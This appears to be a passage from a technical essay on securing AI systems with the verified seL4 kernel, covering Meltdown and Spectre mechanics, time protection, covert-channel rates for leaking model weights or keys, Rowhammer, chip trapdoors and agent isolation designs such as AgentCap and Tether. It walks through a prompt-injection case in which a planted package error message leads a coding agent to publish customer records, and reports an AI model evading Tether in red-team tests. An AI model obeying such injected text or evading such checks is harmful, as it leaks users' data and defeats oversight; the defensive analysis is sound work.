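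Kernel operations have more overhead on multicore systems, because the cores use a lock to take turns in the shared kernel. Zhu reports in a poster abstract that this lock can add around 50% to the time critical kernel operations take. The percentage is high because the operations are so quick. A lock that takes 200 cycles adds 50% to an operation of 400 cycles, but only 5% to one of 4,000.

The effect on a whole program depends on how often it calls the kernel. If it spends a fraction f of its time in these operations, a 50% increase makes it take longer by

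0.5 × f.

A model server whose GPU does nearly all the work might spend 1% of its time there and lose 0.5%, while a busy network service split into many components could spend 30% and lose 15%. The lock would therefore slow large models less than the services around them.

Zhu's alternative runs an independent kernel on each core, the same multikernel design that Proofcraft is trying to verify. It needs no lock inside the kernel, and he finds that operations stay about as fast as on a single core, though moving a running program to another core becomes harder. Researchers at Riverside Research have built a different prototype, in which one core runs the kernel and the others forward their requests to it.

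Memory management can also slow down changing workloads. Programs on seL4 have to create memory objects through capabilities, and Zhu found that allocation becomes slow if the system does all this work when a program requests memory. If the system prepares objects ahead of time, programs don't have to wait for most of this work. An agent platform that creates and destroys hundreds of small containers would need this kind of design.

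### Containers and small virtual machines

Developers who run agents in 2026 mostly use tools built on Linux. A container gives a group of programs their own view of files and network while sharing the host's kernel. gVisor puts a second kernel, running as an ordinary program, between the untrusted code and the host. Firecracker starts a very small virtual machine with its own Linux. Wang and Zheng compare these with Sandlock, their own tool, which restricts ordinary Linux programs through rules in the host's kernel and a supervising program:

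| Tool | Start-up time | Boundary an attacker has to break |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | About 6 ms | The host's Linux kernel, or the supervisor |
| Firejail, Bubblewrap | About 30 ms | The host's Linux kernel |
| Firecracker | About 100 ms | The virtual machine layer, part of which is in the host's kernel |
| gVisor | About 200 ms | gVisor's own kernel, then the host's |
| Docker, without administrator rights | About 300 ms | The host's Linux kernel |

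Wang works for the company that develops Sandlock, and the two call their evaluation preliminary. But the differences are large, and they matter when an agent runs dozens of short commands a minute.

Sandlock also has controls that developers would have to write as separate components on seL4. It can allow a program to fetch a web page but not to upload one, withdraw network access once a package has finished installing, and hold back changes to files until someone approves them. However, Wang and Zheng assume that the host's kernel is secure, a weakness that seL4 addresses. Researchers have also found that AI models can break out of some containers, particularly badly configured ones.

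A developer could combine the two approaches by running Sandlock inside a Linux virtual machine on seL4. Sandlock would control what each command may do, and seL4 would limit the damage if an attacker compromised the guest's Linux kernel.

### How many Linux flaws a microkernel would stop

The value of this extra boundary depends on how often attackers could defeat Linux but would then be stopped by it. A 2018 study by Simon Biggs, Damon Lee and Gernot Heiser estimated that a microkernel design would have eliminated 29% of critical Linux compromises and made another 55% less than critical. The researchers examined publicly listed Linux vulnerabilities rated critical and considered what an attacker could have achieved with each if the same faulty code had run as an isolated program on a microkernel. A flaw in a driver, for example, might then expose one device instead of the whole machine.

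With a verified kernel such as seL4, the share eliminated rose to 40%, because the proof also excludes flaws in the kernel itself.

These figures are a historical estimate. The researchers reasoned about each flaw on paper, without attacking a working system. The mix of flaws may also have changed since then. Alistair Woodman of the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation writes in a seL4 Summit abstract that AI code analysis went from producing useless reports in early 2025 to finding critical vulnerabilities in early 2026. Tools that search differently from people may find different kinds of flaw.

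The study also assumed that developers had split the operating system into isolated parts, as in LionsOS. An unmodified Linux in a virtual machine keeps all its flaws, and any of them can still give an attacker control of the whole guest, including the weights if it is a model server.

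## Meltdown, Spectre and the limits of proof about hardware

In January 2018 researchers published Meltdown and Spectre, two kinds of attack that let a program learn data it is not allowed to read. Both exploit shortcuts that processors take to save time, so they work even on an operating system without bugs. They affected seL4 as well as Linux and Windows. None of seL4's theorems turned out to be false, but the confidentiality theorem covers only leaks through channels in its processor model, which leaves out the timing effects these attacks used.

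### How Meltdown works

A processor needs much longer to fetch data from main memory than to do a simple calculation. To avoid waiting, it runs later instructions early and cancels the results if those instructions should not have run. Cancelling an instruction restores the registers and memory, but any data the instruction fetched stays in the cache, so the next read of that data will be faster.

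*Meltdown* (2018) uses these traces to read the kernel's memory. In simplified form, the attack on one byte goes as follows:

1. The attacker's program sets aside 256 blocks of its own memory, one for each value a byte can have, and makes sure that none of them is in the cache.
2. It tries to read a byte of kernel memory. The page tables forbid this, so the processor prepares to raise a fault.
3. Before the fault takes effect, the processor fetches the byte anyway and runs the next instruction, which reads the block whose number equals the byte.
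4. The processor cancels both instructions. The program never receives the byte, but the block is now in the cache.
5. The program times a read of each block. If block 83 is fast and the others are slow, the secret byte is 83.

The attack can only read a secret that has an address in the attacking program's page tables. Operating systems used to list the kernel's memory in every program's page tables, marked as forbidden, so that the processor did not have to switch tables at each system call. *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) explains that the kernel's part of the tables typically covers all physical memory, so a program that can read the kernel's memory can also read every other program's data.

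### How Spectre works

Spectre exploits a different shortcut. When a program reaches a branch, such as "if the index is within the list, read that entry", the processor predicts the outcome from earlier results and continues before the check is finished. An attacker can send a server many valid indexes, so that the processor predicts the next one will also be valid, and then send one that points far beyond the list. The processor briefly runs the server's code with the bad index, reads a secret, and uses it to choose another memory location to read. It then cancels the work, but the cache again holds a trace of it.

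This makes the server a confused deputy. The server is allowed to read its own secret, so the page tables don't block the read, and its code may be correct by ordinary standards. Trustworthy Systems concludes that Spectre can turn even supposedly trustworthy code into a Trojan, a program that secretly works for an attacker.

Other parts of the processor can leak too. *Fallout* (Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues, 2019) showed that the store buffer, a small queue of pending writes that earlier attacks had not used, can leak data the kernel has just written. Engineers who block leaks one at a time therefore cannot be sure that none remain.

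### Why the theorems survived

Suppose the full state of a machine has two parts: s, which contains the memory and registers in seL4's model, and μ, which contains the caches and other hidden state. The confidentiality theorem guarantees that changing a secret does not affect the part of s that program j can observe. But j can also measure how long its instructions take, which depends on both parts:

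time = f(s, μ).

The theorem does not constrain μ. If the secret has changed μ, j can learn something about the secret from a clock, even though everything the theorem covers stays the same.

Trustworthy Systems had said openly that the proof did not cover timing channels, which people would have to deal with by measurement. The proof was sound, but a buyer who read "secrets do not leak" without that qualification would have underestimated Meltdown.

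Integrity and functional correctness held up better, because neither attack changes another program's memory and the processor still delivers the final results that the model predicts. A program that read the kernel's capability tables through Meltdown would gain no new authority, because it could not use what it read to forge a capability. But a program that learns a password or encryption key can use it to send another component a request that looks legitimate.

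### What seL4's developers changed

Heiser's group had warned about this type of leak before Meltdown became public. Trustworthy Systems' *Crisis* cites a September 2017 paper in which the group's researchers found that the processor instructions for managing caches did not allow full isolation.

*seL4 Version 9.0.0 Release* (April 2018) announced a defence against Meltdown for 64-bit x86 that removes most of the kernel from programs' page tables. A small fixed part remains so that the processor can enter and leave the kernel. Developers can turn the defence off on processors without the flaw. Linux uses a similar defence, originally proposed against a different attack.

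The same release added protection against Spectre attacks on the kernel on x86, implemented in software by default. It does not stop one user program from using Spectre against another. *seL4 releases* lists both new features as unverified, so users of affected chips had to choose between the defences and code covered by the proofs.

Riverside Research's prototype, in which one core runs the kernel for all the others, also keeps the kernel out of programs' page tables. These measures remove the kernel mappings that Meltdown exploits but leave the caches shared.

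### Time protection

Heiser's group wanted a general defence. In *Time Protection*, Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) argue that an operating system should isolate programs' timing as strictly as it isolates their memory. They want the kernel to enforce this without the programs' help, because a malicious program would not cooperate.

Suppose two domains, T and S, take turns on one core. T holds a secret and runs code that tries to leak it, and S can reach the network. Their capabilities don't allow them to communicate, but T can still signal to S by filling parts of the cache during its turn, which slows S's next reads that use those parts. Time protection closes this channel in four steps.

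**Divide the large caches.** A page's physical address determines where in a large cache its data can go. Pages that compete for the same places have the same "colour". For a cache of size C, in which each piece of data has w possible places, and pages of size P, the number of colours is

C ÷ (w × P).

The Arm board that Ge and colleagues used has a 1-megabyte cache with w = 16, which gives 16 colours when pages are 4 kilobytes. If T and S receive memory of different colours, neither can push the other's data out of the cache. seL4 makes this separation fairly easy because programs supply the memory for their own kernel objects. Colouring a program's memory therefore also colours most of the kernel's data about it.

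The core's smallest and fastest caches usually have only one colour, and the operating system cannot divide the branch predictor or the TLB at all. The kernel therefore has to clear all of these at every change of domain.

**Hide how long clearing takes.** If T has changed a lot of data, the processor needs longer to write it back to memory, so S could learn something from the delay. The kernel prevents this by waiting until a fixed time L has passed since the switch began at t₀. S then always starts at

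t₀ + L,

as long as L is at least as long as the slowest possible switch.

**Each domain gets its own kernel.** T and S normally share the kernel's code even when they share no memory, and T can bring parts of that code into the cache by making particular system calls. Ge and colleagues added a capability that lets the root task copy the kernel into each domain's coloured memory. The copies share only a few items, such as the list of ready threads. The kernel reads all of these into the cache at every switch so that the time taken to access them does not depend on T.

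Device interrupts need similar treatment. T could set a timer to go off during S's turn, and S would notice the interrupt. The kernel therefore blocks interrupts that belong to other domains.

Time protection eliminates the covert channel that a Spectre attack needs when the victim and the attacker are in different domains. Heiser (2018) claims in lecture slides that it does the same for Meltdown, but in Meltdown the attacker's own program both leaves the trace and measures it within its own share of the cache. Dividing the cache between domains does not prevent that, so vulnerable processors still need the page-table defence.

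Time protection also has limits on machines with several cores. Programs on different cores can signal to each other by competing for the connection to memory, and Ge and colleagues considered this probably impossible to prevent on the hardware of the time. To confine a program that deliberately leaks information, they assume that only one domain runs at a time across all cores. A large model server would then have to stop whenever a program in another domain ran. Programs from different domains also must not share a core simultaneously through hyperthreading.

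### Leakage before and after

Ge and colleagues tested their version of seL4 on an Intel Haswell Core i7 and an Arm Cortex-A9. For each channel, a sender transmitted random values and a receiver measured timings. The researchers then estimated the average number of bits that a receiver with unlimited computing power could learn from each signal.

Random noise makes this estimate slightly positive even when there is no leak. To allow for this, they shuffled the timings 100 times, which breaks any link with the values sent, and calculated the largest estimate that noise would plausibly produce. The table gives leakage in thousandths of a bit per signal, with this noise limit in brackets.

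| Channel | Intel, unprotected | Intel, protected | Arm, unprotected | Arm, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 (0.6) | 2,000 | 30.2 (39.7) |
| Level 1 instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 (0.5) | 2,500 | 4.9 (5.2) |
| TLB | 2,300 | 16.8 (23.9) | 600 | 1.9 (2.2) |
| Branch history | 1,000 | 0.0 (0.0) | 1,000 | 0.2 (54.4) |
| Level 2 cache | 2,700 | 50.5 (3.7) | 1,900 | 1.4 (1.4) |
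| Receiver's waiting time between turns | 8.3 | 0.6 (0.6) | 1,400 | 210 (237.2) |

Time protection removed almost all the measured leakage, but the level 2 cache on the Intel machine still leaked about 50 thousandths of a bit per signal. Ge and colleagues attribute this to the prefetcher, a circuit that predicts which data the program will need next. When they switched it off, the leak fell to 6.4 thousandths of a bit, just above the noise limit of 4.1.

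The Intel chip also had no instruction to clear only its smallest caches. The kernel had to push out the old contents by reading through a buffer as large as the cache and following a chain of jumps through a second one. This method relies on guesses because Intel does not document how the chip replaces old data.

Some of the Arm results are weak evidence that there is no leak. The test of waiting times had a noise limit of 0.237 bits, so it could have missed a leak of 0.2 bits per signal. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that sampled data can never prove that no leak exists.

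A separate experiment showed why each domain needs its own kernel. The researchers coloured the programs' memory but left them sharing one kernel. The sender signalled by making one of three system calls or doing nothing, and the receiver measured the effect on the cache. This leaked 0.79 bits every 2 milliseconds, or 395 bits a second. With separate kernels, the leak fell to 0.0006 bits per signal.

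They also repeated a known attack on the encryption program GnuPG. A spy program ran on a different core from the victim and monitored the shared cache for traces of one arithmetic function. The gaps between calls to that function revealed the secret key, with long gaps for ones and short gaps for zeros. After they coloured the cache, the spy program could no longer detect the victim's activity.

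### What time protection costs

Switching domains on the Intel machine took about 30 microseconds with time protection, compared with less than 1 without it and 271 if the kernel cleared every cache. The researchers set the fixed switching time at 58.8 microseconds. If each domain's turn lasts 10 milliseconds, switching takes about 0.6% of the time.

Programs also have less cache. With half the cache, most of the researchers' test programs ran less than 2% slower on Intel and less than 1% slower on Arm. The largest slowdown on Arm was 6.5%, for a program that draws three-dimensional scenes. But when that program shared a core with an attacker that constantly filled the cache, it ran about 2% faster with protection than without, because the attacker could no longer push out its data.

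The small number of colours is a bigger problem for AI systems. The Intel machine's level 2 cache has only eight, so at most eight domains can have their own share of it. An agent platform with hundreds of small containers would have to put many of them in the same domain, where time protection does not separate them. Domains also cannot share pages of program code, even read-only ones, so each needs its own copy.

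These experiments covered ordinary processors, not GPUs. An operator could instead give the model its own machine, which removes the shared caches but not every timing channel. A model server could still signal to an outside accomplice by choosing when to answer. A gateway that releases answers only at fixed times would prevent this but would slow replies.

### How much a covert channel can carry

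The danger of a covert channel depends on its speed and on the size of the secret. Take an invented example in which a confined model server sends 100 signals a second to another program through a shared cache. Each signal stands for 0 or 1, and the receiver misreads 10% of them at random. With error rate p and r signals a second, information theory gives the highest rate of reliable communication:

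r × (1 − H(p)), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For p = 0.1, H(p) is about 0.47, so each signal carries about 0.53 bits and the channel carries about 53 bits a second. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key takes about 5 seconds to send, and a terabyte of model weights, which is 8 trillion bits, takes about 4,800 years.

| Channel | Bits per second | 256-bit key | 1 terabyte of weights |
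|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 53 | 5 seconds | 4,800 years |
| Shared kernel, as measured on Intel | 395 | 0.6 seconds | 640 years |
| Separate kernels, if the remaining signal is a real leak | 0.3 | 14 minutes | 850,000 years |
| Invented fast channel | 1,000,000 | Under a millisecond | 93 days |

The third row assumes that the sender still makes 500 attempts a second. Ge and colleagues call the remaining leak "closed or negligible", but they measured it above their noise limit of 0.1 thousandths of a bit. If the leak is real, it is negligible for model weights but not for a key that stays in use for months.

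Slow channels are therefore a minor threat to large models but a serious one to small secrets such as encryption keys. Companies often store weights encrypted, so a thief who already has the encrypted file needs only the key. The kernel's limits on copying large amounts of data out of the machine would not prevent the theft of that key. A designer can reduce this risk by keeping long-term keys in a separate chip, so the model server never has them.

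A covert channel also needs two cooperating programs. In the confinement case, the sender has to be malicious or under an attacker's control, and the receiver needs some way to pass on the data it receives. A side channel such as the one in GnuPG works without the victim's cooperation, but it reveals only what the victim's normal operation exposes.

### A processor instruction for clearing state

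Ge and colleagues concluded that software alone could not fully close the channels, so chip designers would have to help. Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection* describes fence.t, an instruction that researchers at ETH Zurich designed for RISC-V processors. It clears all the hidden state in a core and waits until a set time. Trustworthy Systems reports that it is effective and adds little overhead. A RISC-V working group is considering the instruction for the standard, and the company PlanV will formally verify the circuit.

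*Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) explains that the fence.t instruction matters for proof as well as speed. To prove that reading through a large buffer clears a cache, researchers would need an exact model of how the chip chooses which data to replace, and manufacturers are unlikely to provide one. With fence.t, the proof can assume that the instruction works as described.

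Cheshire, an experimental RISC-V platform, has the instruction and a large cache that the kernel can divide into parts of different sizes and clear separately. Most computers have neither feature.

### The proof in 2026

Researchers have worked out what a proof of time protection would have to show, but they have not finished the proof. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) expresses time protection in a form that connects with seL4's existing confidentiality proof. This approach avoids calculating how long each instruction takes, because S's speed cannot depend on anything T did if S's share of the cache is untouched, the rest of the hidden state has a fixed value, and S starts at a fixed time.

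The kernel complicates this, because it also uses memory while it works for T. Let touched(T) be the set of addresses that the kernel uses during T's turn. The proof has to show, apart from the few shared items, that

touched(T) ⊆ addresses that belong to T.

The team first tried to make the specification record every address as the kernel touched it. Sison (2026) reports in *Where are we with Time Protection?* that this meant more than 125 changes to the record. Many existing proofs relied on certain operations changing nothing, and more than 685 proof failures remained after the team had fixed others. The C code also touches addresses that the abstract specification does not mention, so refinement would not extend the result to the code.

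The new approach fixes the permitted set in advance. The team proves that the kernel's references to objects never point outside this set, and then has to show that the C code passes a matching check wherever it uses memory. In September 2026 the team was still working on the first proof for the abstract specification. It is starting with domains that do not communicate, on 64-bit RISC-V, and plans to verify one-way communication later. The project was on hold for lack of money until Germany's Cyberagentur began funding it in January 2025.

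The fixed waiting time, L, must also be long enough for every switch. If one takes longer, S starts late and may learn something from the delay. Heiser's group is therefore repeating its analysis of the kernel's longest possible running times for a 64-bit RISC-V processor, according to a seL4 Summit abstract.

### One-way communication

Most useful systems need some communication between domains. Suppose S may send data to T through a page that T can only read, and T may not send anything back. Under the confidentiality theorem, this channel counts as one-way. But T's reads change which parts of the page are in the cache, and S can detect the difference the next time it uses those parts. T can therefore signal to S by choosing what to read.

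Varun Sethu, a student in Heiser's group, tested ways to prevent this on ordinary hardware. According to Sison's slides, the kernel can copy each page into separate memory during the switch, which closes the channel but adds 19% to 34% overhead per page. The designer can instead reserve colours for shared pages, but this wastes cache, and the kernel must still clear the reserved part at each switch. Reading other data to clear it still left a leak when the shared area was large. The group is now using Cheshire, where the kernel can clear just the shared part of the cache, and is adding the fixed delay that this also needs.

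### Rowhammer and other memory faults

Leaks undermine only confidentiality. Faults are worse because they break an assumption behind every seL4 theorem, that memory keeps what the kernel writes there. Trustworthy Systems gives the example of a cosmic ray that randomly flips a bit, after which the proof's predictions no longer apply.

Rowhammer lets an attacker cause such changes on purpose. Memory chips store bits as small electric charges in closely packed rows. If a program repeatedly reads two rows, bypassing the cache, the rows beside them can lose enough charge to flip some of their bits.

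The hostile program H can read page P but not write to it, and the page tables record that restriction in a single bit. If H repeatedly reads its own memory, as its capabilities allow, and this happens to flip that bit, H can write to P. H has made no improper system call and the kernel's code has run correctly, yet the integrity theorem's conclusion is now false. A flipped bit in a page-table address could be worse, because it could give H access to a different page, perhaps one that holds page tables. Google researchers showed in 2015 that an ordinary program could take over a Linux machine by flipping bits in page tables.

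Graphics memory is also vulnerable. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar flipped bits in the memory of an Nvidia A6000 and ruined the accuracy of image-recognition models by changing single bits in their weights. seL4's proofs do not cover GPU memory, so such an attack does not contradict them, but it could disable a model that a designer uses to check another model's outputs. A GPU also has its own page tables. If an attacker changed those, the GPU might reach the computer's main memory through direct memory access, unless an IOMMU stopped it.

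The most common defence is error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits with each word. The usual type corrects one wrong bit per word and detects two, but three or more can go undetected. Newer memory chips also try to detect rapid repeated reads and refresh the neighbouring rows before their bits flip, with mixed success.

seL4 allows a further precaution, because the root task decides which physical memory each program receives. A designer could leave unused rows between a hostile program's memory and everyone else's. This requires knowing which addresses are neighbours on the chip, and manufacturers often keep that secret. Page colouring does not do the same job, because it separates pages by their place in the cache and not by their place on the memory chip.

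### Trapdoors built into the chip

Someone involved in designing or manufacturing a processor could add a hidden function, such as one that grants kernel mode to any program that loads a particular secret number into a register. Every seL4 theorem assumes that the processor matches its model and that nobody has tampered with it, so such a trapdoor would defeat integrity, confidentiality and functional correctness, as well as time protection and any other software on the machine.

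Testing is unlikely to find it. If the secret number has 64 bits, a tester who tries a billion numbers a second needs up to

2⁶⁴ ÷ 10⁹ seconds,

or about 585 years, to try them all. The trigger might also be a sequence of several numbers. Someone who knows the number needs one attempt.

Open processor designs help because outsiders can examine them and prove things about them. In a seL4 Summit abstract, Liam Murphy of UNSW Sydney describes how his group extracts verified specifications from the source designs of devices on Serengeti, its own open RISC-V chip design. The specifications are meant to support proofs about drivers, and the work also establishes that the devices have no design faults. A similar proof for a whole processor could rule out a trapdoor in the source design.

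It could not rule out one that someone added later, in the software that turns the design into a circuit layout or at the factory. To find that, engineers would have to compare finished chips with the layout under a microscope. Thorough inspection often destroys the chip, so they can examine only samples. If a factory altered a fraction q of its chips and inspectors checked n at random without ever missing an alteration, the probability that they would find none is

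(1 − q)ⁿ.

If 1% of chips are altered and a random 100 are inspected, the chance that the inspection misses every altered chip is about 37%. An attacker who altered only one customer's chips could make the altered fraction much smaller.

A buyer with enough money can run the same calculation on processors from different manufacturers and act only if the results agree. A trapdoor in one chip then cannot change the outcome by itself, although it can still leak any data that chip receives. This approach works better for a small controller that approves actions than for a large model server, which would need a second set of expensive hardware.

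## An AI agent on a verified kernel: the risk in the authority people grant

An AI agent is a program that carries out actions chosen by a language model. It could do harm with the access its owner gave it even if the processor matched its formal model, timing leaked no information, and the kernel enforced every capability exactly.

Owners tend to give AI agents a lot of authority. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) examines OpenClaw, an open-source assistant released in November 2025, and three similar agents. To act for a user, such an agent needs keys for online services, account passwords and access to local files. All four mix trusted and untrusted text in the same model input, and their checks on file access run at the same privilege level as the code that processes input. Pirch and colleagues think ordinary operating-system techniques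 could fix many of these weaknesses, but they call some of the agents' abilities insecure by design. A verified kernel could supply the missing separation, but someone would still have to decide what each part of the agent may do.

### Five components and twenty pairs

Take an invented software company whose agent fixes bugs. The system has five components:

- The agent, which includes the model, edits source code and decides what to do next.
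- The file server holds the source code in one folder and customer records in another.
- The build server compiles the code, tests it and publishes releases.
- The network proxy is the only component that can use the network card.
- The credential store holds the password for the site where customers download releases.

The agent can open only the source code. The build server can read both folders, because some bugs appear only with real customer records. It also downloads other people's software packages through the proxy, and it gets the password from the credential store whenever it publishes a release.

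Each connection carries requests one way and answers the other way, so it counts as two directed pairs. Five components make 5 × 4 = 20 directed pairs. In the table, "Yes" means the kernel lets the component on the left send data directly to the one at the top.

| From | To agent | To file server | To build server | To proxy | To credential store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | – | Yes | Yes | Via build server | Via build server |
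| File server | Yes | – | Yes | Via build server | Via build server |
| Build server | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Proxy | Via build server | Via build server | Yes | – | Via build server |
| Credential store | Via build server | Via build server | Yes | Via build server | – |

The kernel permits ten pairs and forbids ten. But let D be the set of permitted pairs and B the build server. For every forbidden pair (X, Y),

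(X, B) ∈ D and (B, Y) ∈ D.

Data can therefore get from any component to any other in at most two steps. The agent has direct authority over the objects for which it holds capabilities, and indirect authority over whatever it can get other components to do.

The second kind is an upper limit, because the build server's code may refuse to pass something on. But the protection then comes from that code, which seL4's proofs do not cover.

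### Using a password the agent does not have

An attacker can exploit this layout without breaking into anything:

1. The attacker publishes a software package that fails with an error message. The message tells AI agents to add the customer records to the next release.
2. The build server downloads the package, runs the tests and returns the error message to the agent.
3. The model follows the message as if its owner had written it. This is called prompt injection. The agent adds the customer records to the list of files in the release, which is part of the source code.
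4. The agent asks the build server to publish.
5. The build server reads the records, gets the password and uploads everything to the public site.

The agent could not open the records or log in to the site itself. The build server did both with its own authority, so it was a confused deputy, like the compiler in Heiser's example. Every message used a permitted connection, and all of seL4's theorems still held.

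The standard remedy in capability systems is to make the agent supply a capability for every file it asks to include in the release. The agent has no capability for the customer records, so the request would fail. On seL4, passing capabilities while the system runs would put the agent and the build server under one label in the integrity theorem. A designer who wants them under separate labels could instead fix the build server's access at start-up.

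This remedy protects the records but not the password. If the attacker used the message to tell the agent to add a back door to the product, the agent could supply a capability for every file involved. The build server's job is to publish source code, and the request would look like any other.

The tests are another risk because the agent writes some of them. If the build server runs a test inside its own component, the test can use all of the build server's capabilities, so the agent can use them without tricking the build server. Each test needs to run in a fresh component that has capabilities only for that test's input and output.

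In *AgentCap*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) apply capabilities to agents' requests instead of kernel objects. Before each action, a policy engine outside the model decides whether to issue a signed token for that action, valid for a short time and a limited number of uses. An agent can pass a token to another agent, but the passed token must cover the same action and resource, and it cannot allow more uses or last longer. They stress that receiving a message does not give an agent any authority, so it can still act only with its own tokens.

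That principle does not help when the receiver's authority is too broad, as the build server's is, so AgentCap also checks where important details came from. In one example, a transaction record contains a hidden instruction to pay an attacker. The engine refuses the payment because the recipient's name appears only in untrusted text, but it would allow a payment to someone the user had named.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two public sets of prompt-injection attacks, with 949 and 1,054 cases. No attack succeeded when the agent used GPT-5.4. However, they ran each test only once. The protection also depends on a person correctly labelling which sources are trusted. In the software company, someone would have to realise that error messages are untrusted.

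### Narrowing the grants

The owner can also reduce what each component may do. Each row below adds a change to those above it. The last two columns count the pairs of components that can communicate directly, and the pairs that can communicate either directly or through other components.

| Change | What the agent can no longer cause | What the owner loses | Direct | Direct or indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
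| None | – | – | 10 | 20 |
| The build server cannot read customer records | A release that contains them | Tests on real data | 10 | 20 |
| The credential store issues a one-time password after a person approves a release | A release that nobody approved | Automatic fixes overnight | 10 | 20 |
| The proxy contacts only one package site and the download site | Uploads of source code to other sites | Packages from elsewhere | 10 | 20 |
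| The build server loses the proxy and the credential store | Any network traffic | Automatic downloads and releases | 6 | 6 |
| The agent loses its connection to the build server | Builds and tests whenever it likes | An agent that tests its own changes | 4 | 6 |

The first three changes prevent serious harm without removing any connections, so anyone judging a system needs the details of each grant as much as a diagram of which components can communicate. Removing the customer records probably gives the most protection for the least inconvenience, because the company can use invented records for most tests. Limiting the proxy to a short list of sites is more inconvenient and still leaves a gap, since the agent could encode a secret in the names of the packages it requests.

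After the last change, the agent and the build server are still connected indirectly, because the server compiles the source code the agent writes when a person starts a build. The agent can now only propose edits for people to test and publish. That is still useful, but much less than the company wanted. The approvals protect customers only if someone reads the changes carefully.

### Why capabilities cannot express a rule about the past

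Suppose the company now wants the agent to answer complaints too. The agent has to read customer records for some tasks and send email for others. The owner wants a rule that the agent must not send email after reading customer data.

Consider two histories. In one, the agent reads a customer record and then tries to send an email. In the other, it reads a public manual first. The agent holds the same capabilities in both cases, because reading does not change them. The kernel decides from those capabilities:

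same request and same capabilities ⟹ same answer.

The rule requires different answers in the two cases, so no fixed set of capabilities can express it. The agent can send in both cases if it has the mail capability and in neither if it doesn't.

The kernel may not even detect that the agent has read anything. Once a page is in the agent's memory space, the processor handles reads without calling the kernel. If the record arrives in a message, the kernel copies it without interpreting it. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for an operating system for agents, describes the same gap in ordinary systems. A hidden instruction in a tool's answer is well-formed data and breaks no rule about system calls. An agent that writes a file because of a false memory makes the same system call as one that writes it for a good reason.

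A supervisor program above the kernel can keep history that the kernel does not. It could revoke the agent's mail capability before giving it a customer record, and the kernel would enforce the revocation. To restore email safely, the supervisor would have to destroy the agent and start a new copy with an empty memory, much as the manager in the two-network terminal restarts its router. The new copy would have forgotten its task. The supervisor would also have to track copies of the record, because the old agent could have saved one in the source code for the new agent to find.

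Many useful rules depend on history in this way. *Sapien* (2026) describes a refund agent that must list recent transactions before it sends money, and may then pay only a sender and an amount from the past week's list. Nobody could write those names and amounts into a policy beforehand. *LEANGUARD* (2026) adds rules that allow a change at most once, even if the agent retries after an unclear response. Commercial products offer similar rules. An Amazon Web Services product lets customers require approval before a transfer or cap total spending.

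### AgenticOS

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most sweeping of these designs. Before an agent starts, it submits a manifest listing the documents, websites, tools and outputs its task needs, instead of requesting files or network connections as such. The system then builds an environment that contains only the functions those items require. If the manifest doesn't mention the network, the agent's program has no function for using it.

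Zhao and colleagues propose isolating the agents with a small kernel, which they want to verify along the lines of seL4. A layer above the kernel would check each request against the manifest, and a gateway would carry out actions in the outside world. The gateway would keep all passwords, so an agent could use an account without being able to copy its password.

This alone would not have stopped the confused build server, which also kept the password from the agent. Zhao and colleagues recognise that permitted requests can combine into a leak. An agent might fetch a document, summarise it, save the summary and upload it, with each step allowed. They want the system to label data by its source, track the labels from step to step, and ask a person before a risky upload.

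The AgenticOS paper also acknowledges that no program can work out the true purpose of arbitrary code, so the system would have to limit what the code can do. One drawback is that existing Linux programs could not run unmodified inside the agent's environment. AgenticOS is a conceptual architecture, with no measurements of attacks or speed. The parts that interpret requests and build each environment would also be much more complex than the kernel.

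### Tether

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) built and tested Tether, a system that enforces rules about earlier actions and works with ordinary Linux commands. Tether runs each command on a temporary copy of the file system, records its system calls and holds back its network requests. It then translates these records into simple actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and checks them against a policy. It makes the changes permanent only if the policy allows every action.

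Every file has a label, σ, on a scale from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. The agent has a label too, T, which starts at Public. When the agent reads file r, T becomes

T ⊔ σ(r),

where ⊔ picks the more restrictive of two labels on this scale. The owner's rule about email then takes one line:

allow sending only if T = Public.

If the customer records are Sensitive, T becomes Sensitive as soon as the agent reads one, and Tether blocks any later email in that session.

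A copy also keeps the label of the original. In Sistla and colleagues' example, an agent uploads a harmless report, which Tether allows. The agent then copies a confidential inventory over the report and runs the same upload command again. Tether blocks it because the report now has the inventory's label.

The researchers proved properties of their policy in Lean, a proof assistant. One theorem states that if a run starts without Secret data, none ever reaches the agent, whatever sequence of actions it tries. Such checks are valuable because the full policy has 24 rules. But the theorems cover only the simple actions, and the researchers tested but did not prove the translation from system calls to those actions. Linux offers many ways to copy a file, and if Tether misses one, the policy uses the wrong label. An AI model instructed to get past Tether succeeded in 40% of attempts against an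 early version and none against the third, after the researchers had fixed the gaps it exposed.

On two sets of recorded coding sessions, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope. It also wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless sessions, or 4.7%. Fifty of these involved unrequested edits to protected files, and 17 involved commands, such as a search of the whole disk, that open secret files unnecessarily.

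The researchers compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding tool in which a second language model reviews commands. Auto Mode caught 91.6% of the same attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of harmless sessions. When the researchers gave it Tether's policy, it wrongly blocked only 3.5% of harmless sessions, but it also caught fewer attacks, 89.2%.

The perfect score applies only "within its scope". Sistla and colleagues found that 28.2% of sessions in one set and 22.1% in the other could be judged only by understanding their content, as when an agent writes harmful code in a file it is allowed to edit. They also improved the policy by testing it on benchmark sessions, so false alarms may be more common on new tasks.

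Tether's security depends completely on the Linux kernel underneath it. As with Sandlock, a designer could run Tether in a Linux virtual machine on seL4, but an attacker who compromised Linux could still switch Tether off.

### Containment verification

In containment verification, Moon and Varshney verify the agent framework, the program that carries out the model's choices. Their proof treats the model as a procedure with no code, which may return any action of the permitted types at any time. The proof therefore holds however clever, badly trained or hostile the model is.

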